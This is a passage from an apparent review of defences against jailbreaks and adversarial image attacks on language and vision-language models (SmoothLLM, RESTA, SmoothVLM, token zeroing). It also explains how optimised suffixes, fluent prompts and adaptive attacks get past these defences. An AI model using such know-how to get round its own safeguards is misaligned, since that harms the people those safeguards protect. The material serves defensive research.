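None of these proofs covers an attacker who changes the whole image slightly, as in the usual tests with Square Attack, because every band and every masked view then contains part of the perturbation. STRAP-ViT would probably fail too, because a faint change to all the tokens may leave none of them looking unusual, and transforming all of them would destroy the picture.

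## Random changes to the inputs of language and vision-language models

If a flexible list of tokens gives vision transformers a defence that convolutional networks lack, large language models (LLMs) should have it too, because nearly all of them are transformers. Experiments on LLMs can test whether random changes to the input protect a transformer outside image classification, but not whether architecture matters, because there is no widely used convolutional language model to compare them with. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, process both text and image tokens.

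The attacker's goal also changes. Developers train LLMs to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that makes the model comply anyway.

### How text tokens differ from image tokens

A ViT computes each token from pixel values, so a slightly brighter patch produces a slightly different token. Text tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up an embedding for each one. Text therefore has no equivalent of faint pixel noise. A random change either leaves a token as it is or replaces it with another, whose embedding may be quite different.

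Word order also carries more meaning than the order of image patches, so a defender can't shuffle a sentence as freely as a picture. Swapping two words turns "the dog bit the man" into "the man bit the dog", whereas a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after two patches are swapped.

Random character changes can disturb the tokens far more than the number of changed characters suggests. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, usually keeps a common word whole but splits an unfamiliar string into pieces. It might keep "wonderful" as one token but split "wondxrful" into five, which would also move every later token four places along. Random character changes therefore rely on a transformer's ability to process inputs of different lengths.

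### SmoothLLM

In *SMOOTHLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) proposed a defence that makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each. It can insert new characters, replace scattered ones or overwrite one contiguous run. The model answers every copy, and SmoothLLM uses a list of telltale phrases or another model to identify which answers are jailbreaks. If more than half are, it returns one of them. Otherwise, it returns one of the harmless answers.

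The idea came from attacks that add an optimised suffix, a mostly unreadable string of characters, to a harmful request. These suffixes succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2, two open models from 2023. Changing 10% of a suffix's characters, by insertion or in one contiguous run, cut the success rate to below 1%. (One figure caption in the paper credits scattered replacements instead.)

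The defence doesn't know where a suffix begins, so it changes characters throughout the prompt. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the attack fails on one altered copy. With $N$ copies, the defence succeeds with probability

$$P=\sum_{k\,\ge\,N/2}\frac{N!}{k!\,(N-k)!}\;\alpha^{k}\,(1-\alpha)^{N-k}$$

If each altered copy has an 80% chance of stopping the attack ($\alpha=0.8$), a vote over ten copies has a 99.4% chance of stopping it. With $\alpha=0.3$, that chance is only 15.0%. Voting therefore helps when a single altered copy usually stops the attack and does harm when it usually doesn't.

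$\alpha$ should be high for optimised suffixes. The attack prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of such a prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If two changes are enough to break the attack, it will fail on nearly every copy.

SmoothLLM therefore works differently from patch permutation in Gu and colleagues' experiments, where randomness disturbed the attacker's search for a perturbation. SmoothLLM breaks a completed attack, and its vote removes much of the randomness from the outcome.

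### What SmoothLLM costs

Robey and colleagues called the loss in ordinary performance modest. When they changed 5% of the characters in each of 20 copies of a prompt, accuracy on questions about everyday physical situations fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna.

Later tests of instruction following showed much larger losses. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured a fall from 38.1% to 19.8% for a small Vicuna model and from 61.6% to 31.3% for the newer Qwen2.5. Damaged text may affect these tasks more because a typo can hide a detail of the instruction.

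Robey and colleagues also describe a variant with no loss on instruction following. It answers the original prompt unless nearly all the altered copies produce jailbreaks. Taken literally, this rule would answer the original attacked prompt whenever its altered copies failed to produce jailbreaks, so the published description is probably incomplete.

Lin and colleagues repair each altered copy before the model answers it, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing. Vicuna's accuracy then recovered to 36.7%, and the success rate of optimised suffixes fell to 0%, compared with 8.6% under SmoothLLM. Much of the accuracy lost under SmoothLLM therefore seems to come from garbled text rather than from randomness itself. However, this version had learned which kind of repair to use for each prompt, and accuracy was 30.5% when repairs were chosen at random.

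### Adaptive attacks and fluent prompts

Robey and colleagues tested attacks designed against SmoothLLM and found them no stronger than ordinary ones. Later evaluations were less favourable. When Lin and colleagues adapted an attack that writes fluent prompts, its success rate against SmoothLLM rose on all four models they tested. On Vicuna it rose from 52% to 60%, still below the 98% reached without a defence.

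*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports adaptive attacks that fully or substantially broke 12 well-known LLM defences. Their success rates were above 90% against most of the defences, while the papers that introduced these defences had mostly reported rates near zero. Stopping a fixed set of old attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust.

Fluent prompts can also defeat SmoothLLM without being adapted to it. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested 100 jailbreak prompts, collected mainly from public sources, on six open models. The mean success rate was 13.33% without a defence and 15.17% with SmoothLLM. They attribute this to the failure of SmoothLLM's locality assumption, which is that an attack depends on a short, fragile string. The harmful request in a fluent prompt lies in its overall meaning, which survives a few typos.

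These averages combine very different results from the six models. Four refused every prompt even without a defence. SmoothLLM raised the attack success rate against Phi-4 from 24% to 38% and lowered it against Granite 4.1 from 56% to 49%. The rise on Phi-4 would be statistically significant on its own ($p\approx0.03$), but it is the largest rise in 30 comparisons between models and defences, so it may be due to chance.

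### Noise on the embeddings

A defender can avoid the problem of discrete text by adding noise after the model has converted tokens into embeddings. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called RESTA. It makes ten noisy copies of the embedded prompt and chooses each of the first 20 tokens of the answer by a vote over the model's predictions from those copies. The model then generates the rest of the answer from the original prompt, because an answer that starts as a refusal usually stays one.

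One type of noise changes only the length of an embedding $e$:

$$e' = e+z\,\frac{e}{\|e\|}$$

where $z$ is a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The aim is to preserve the vector's direction, which may carry much of the token's meaning. If $z$ is below $-\|e\|$, however, the noise reverses the direction.

The table gives results for a larger Vicuna model. The win rate is how often a judge model picked Vicuna's answers over reference answers. The two character-noise rows use RESTA's voting but change characters instead of embeddings, with settings chosen separately for each attack.

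| Defence | Success of optimised suffixes (%) | Success of fluent attack prompts (%) | Win rate (%) | Instruction-following accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 84.1 | 61.5 | 47 |
| SmoothLLM | 7 | 65.8 | 27.8 | 24 |
| Character noise, set for suffixes | 44 | – | 47.5 | 31.4 |
| Character noise, set for fluent prompts | – | 63.4 | 46.1 | 32.3 |
| Embedding noise, $\sigma=0.4$ | – | 50 | 60.5 | 44.4 |
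| Embedding noise, $\sigma=0.8$ | 9 | – | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| Embedding noise, $\sigma=1.0$ | 2 | 30.4 | 50.3 | 27.5 |

The most informative comparison is between character noise and embedding noise at the same instruction-following accuracy, 31.4%. Optimised suffixes succeeded 44% of the time against character noise and 9% against embedding noise. Both defences used the same voting, so the advantage of embedding noise came from where and how it added randomness.

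In Gu and colleagues' taxonomy, embedding noise is additive and character changes are non-additive. Non-additive randomness is therefore not always better, even for a transformer. But Hase and colleagues used published attack prompts, none of them designed against RESTA, so their results don't show how well RESTA would withstand an averaging attack.

### Embedding noise in vision-language models

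A vision-language model commonly processes images with a ViT, called its vision encoder. A small network converts the encoder's output tokens to the language model's input format, and the language model processes them together with the text tokens.

*Directional Embedding Smoothing for Robust Vision Language Models* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) extended RESTA to this combined sequence. Noise along each embedding's own direction again gave a better trade-off than noise in all directions. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the directional noise reduced the jailbreak success rate from 50.13% to 25.93%, while accuracy on science questions fell from 64.07% to 61.42%. On Gemma-3-4B, the success rate fell from 56.31% to 28.51% and accuracy from 71.42% to 69.32%.

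The noise has only a small downside, but about half of the successful attacks still work. The best noise level was 0.005 for LLaVA and 0.425 for Gemma, so a defender would have to tune it for each model. Because the noise affects text and image tokens together, it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the image tokens. Wang and colleagues list adaptive attacks as future work.

### SmoothVLM and random pixel masks

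*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies SmoothLLM's procedure to pictures. Its defence, SmoothVLM, is designed for adversarial patches that make a model produce text the attacker chose. It makes several copies of the picture and sets a random 5% to 20% of the pixels in each to zero. The model answers every copy, and another language model judges which answers match the attacker's goal. SmoothVLM then returns one of the answers that agree with the majority verdict.

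On LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, the defence reduced the success rate of previously successful attacks to between 0% and 5%. Between 67.3% and 95.0% of the answers matched the meaning of the answer to the clean picture, so stopping the attack doesn't guarantee a correct answer. At the lower end, nearly a third of the answers were still wrong or distorted. The model also has to run 10 to 20 times per picture.

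SmoothVLM masks individual pixels, so it doesn't use the transformer's ability to leave out tokens. Masking 10% of the pixels changes about 26 of the 256 pixels in a 16 by 16 image patch, so practically every token changes and none is removed. A defender could use the same masks with a CNN as the vision encoder.

Sun and colleagues also tried an averaging attack, and its success rate stayed very low. Even after 8,000 steps, the optimisation had difficulty reaching the loss needed for a successful attack, and they thought a more thorough attack would take too much computation. This is a weak argument for robustness, because Xie and colleagues had also thought averaging would take too much computation, and EOT later broke their defence. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to perturbations that change the whole picture slightly.

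### Partial views as guidance

Other defences show the model several crops of a picture and take a vote among its answers. This can stop an attack, but it also makes answers about clean pictures worse, because a crop may leave out the object the question is about.

In *Defending LVLMs Against Vision Attacks Through Partial-Perception Supervision*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the partial views as guidance instead. The model first answers from a partial picture, then sees the full picture together with that answer and can revise its response. They noticed that models are less confident about attacked pictures, so the guidance should have more influence on those than on clean ones. The method needs no training or access to the model's weights. It reduced the average attack success rate by 76.3% across six datasets and three models.

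The language model thus weights each view itself, whereas SmoothVLM counts votes. This should preserve more accuracy on clean pictures, since the model can keep its original answer. It may also be a weakness, because an attacker who knows the method could try to make the model ignore the guidance.

Cropping may also help by moving an attacker's pattern out of alignment with the patch grid. However, researchers showed in July 2026 that an outsider can infer a deployed model's patch size from its answers, which weakens defences that rely on keeping the grid secret.

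### Finding and zeroing a few image tokens

In *Localization then Neutralization* (ICML 2026), Zhang, Ma and colleagues present a defence that removes selected tokens instead of random ones. They first tested which image tokens an attack depends on. They took an image with a faint perturbation that made Qwen2-VL output a particular string, replaced a short run of its image tokens with zeros, and moved this window along the sequence. The attack still worked at most positions, but its success rate dropped sharply at a few narrow ones.

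The defence has to find these tokens without knowing the attacker's goal. It uses the vector $h_1$, the last hidden layer's output from which the model predicts the first token of its answer, and gives image token $e_j$ the score

$$s_j=\big\|\nabla_{e_j}\|h_1\|\big\|$$

Each token's score measures how much a small change to that token would change the length of $h_1$. The defence computes all the scores in one forward and backward pass, then sets the highest-scoring 5% of image tokens to zero. LLaVA-1.5 represents a picture with 576 tokens, so about 29 are set to zero.

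Zhang and colleagues chose this score because the probability of the first output token reveals little about an attack when the attacker's text begins with the same word as the normal answer, such as "I". In such cases, attacks succeeded 30.91% of the time when the defence used the probability and 24.55% when it used the length of $h_1$. When the first words differed, both versions reduced success to 0.91%.

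They also prove that their score ranks tokens in nearly the same order as the gradient of the attacker's full objective. But the proof assumes that the attack pushes $h_1$ almost exactly along its own direction, which is most of what they needed to prove, so the experiments are better evidence.

Across five attack goals, the defence reduced the attacks' average success rate from 90.54% to 0% on Qwen2-VL, from 99.09% to 1.64% on Phi-3-Vision and from 99.64% to 1.27% on LLaVA-1.5. Performance on MM-Vet, a test of varied vision and language skills, hardly changed. Average running time rose from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds.

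The defence did less well against attacks that change the text as well as the image, which is unsurprising because it removes only image tokens. It reduced one such attack's success rate from 98.18% to 24.55% and another's from 30.91% to 20.91%.

The defence makes no random draws, so an attacker who knows the method doesn't need to average over them. They might spread the attack over more tokens or keep the important tokens' scores low. Zhang and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work, so the near-zero success rates apply only to attacks that weren't designed to get around the defence.

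### Concentration in tokens and locality in pixels

The sliding-window test shows that some attacks depend heavily on a few tokens, but not that those tokens are enough by themselves. An attack could still work with any one of the other windows removed, but fail if all of them were removed together.

Nor does it show that the perturbation occupies a small part of the picture. The tokens in this test come out of the vision encoder, where attention has already mixed information from all the image patches. If $x_i$ is image patch $i$ and $\delta_i$ the attacker's change to it, the change in output token $j$ is approximately

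$$\Delta e_j \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial e_j}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i$$

Hundreds of faint changes across the picture can add up in one token. Zeroing that token may stop the attack, even though restoring any single image patch to its original pixels would barely weaken the attack.

Concentration also differs from the locality that matters for patch permutation, where a local perturbation is one that keeps its effect when its parts move. An attack concentrated in a few output tokens might still depend on the exact arrangement of the pixels, so shuffling the image could break it, while an attack that involves every token might survive any shuffle. Zhang and colleagues removed tokens without moving image patches, so their results neither support nor contradict Gu and colleagues' conjecture.

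When an attack is concentrated in a few important tokens, that helps a defender who drops tokens at random only if losing a few of them is enough to stop the attack. Suppose an attack depends on 29 tokens and the defender drops each token with a probability of 10%. The defender drops at least one of the 29 in 95% of draws, but only about three on average. The defence by Zhang and colleagues removes its 29 highest-scoring tokens together, so its success doesn't establish that random dropping would work.

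Some newer vision-language models have no separate vision encoder. Zhou (2026) explains in *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* that an encoder weakens fine local detail, while encoder-free models pass image patches directly into the language model's token stream. Each image token at the input of an encoder-free model corresponds much more closely to one part of the picture. Repeating the sliding-window test on these tokens would show whether the attack is concentrated in the picture itself or only in the encoder's output.
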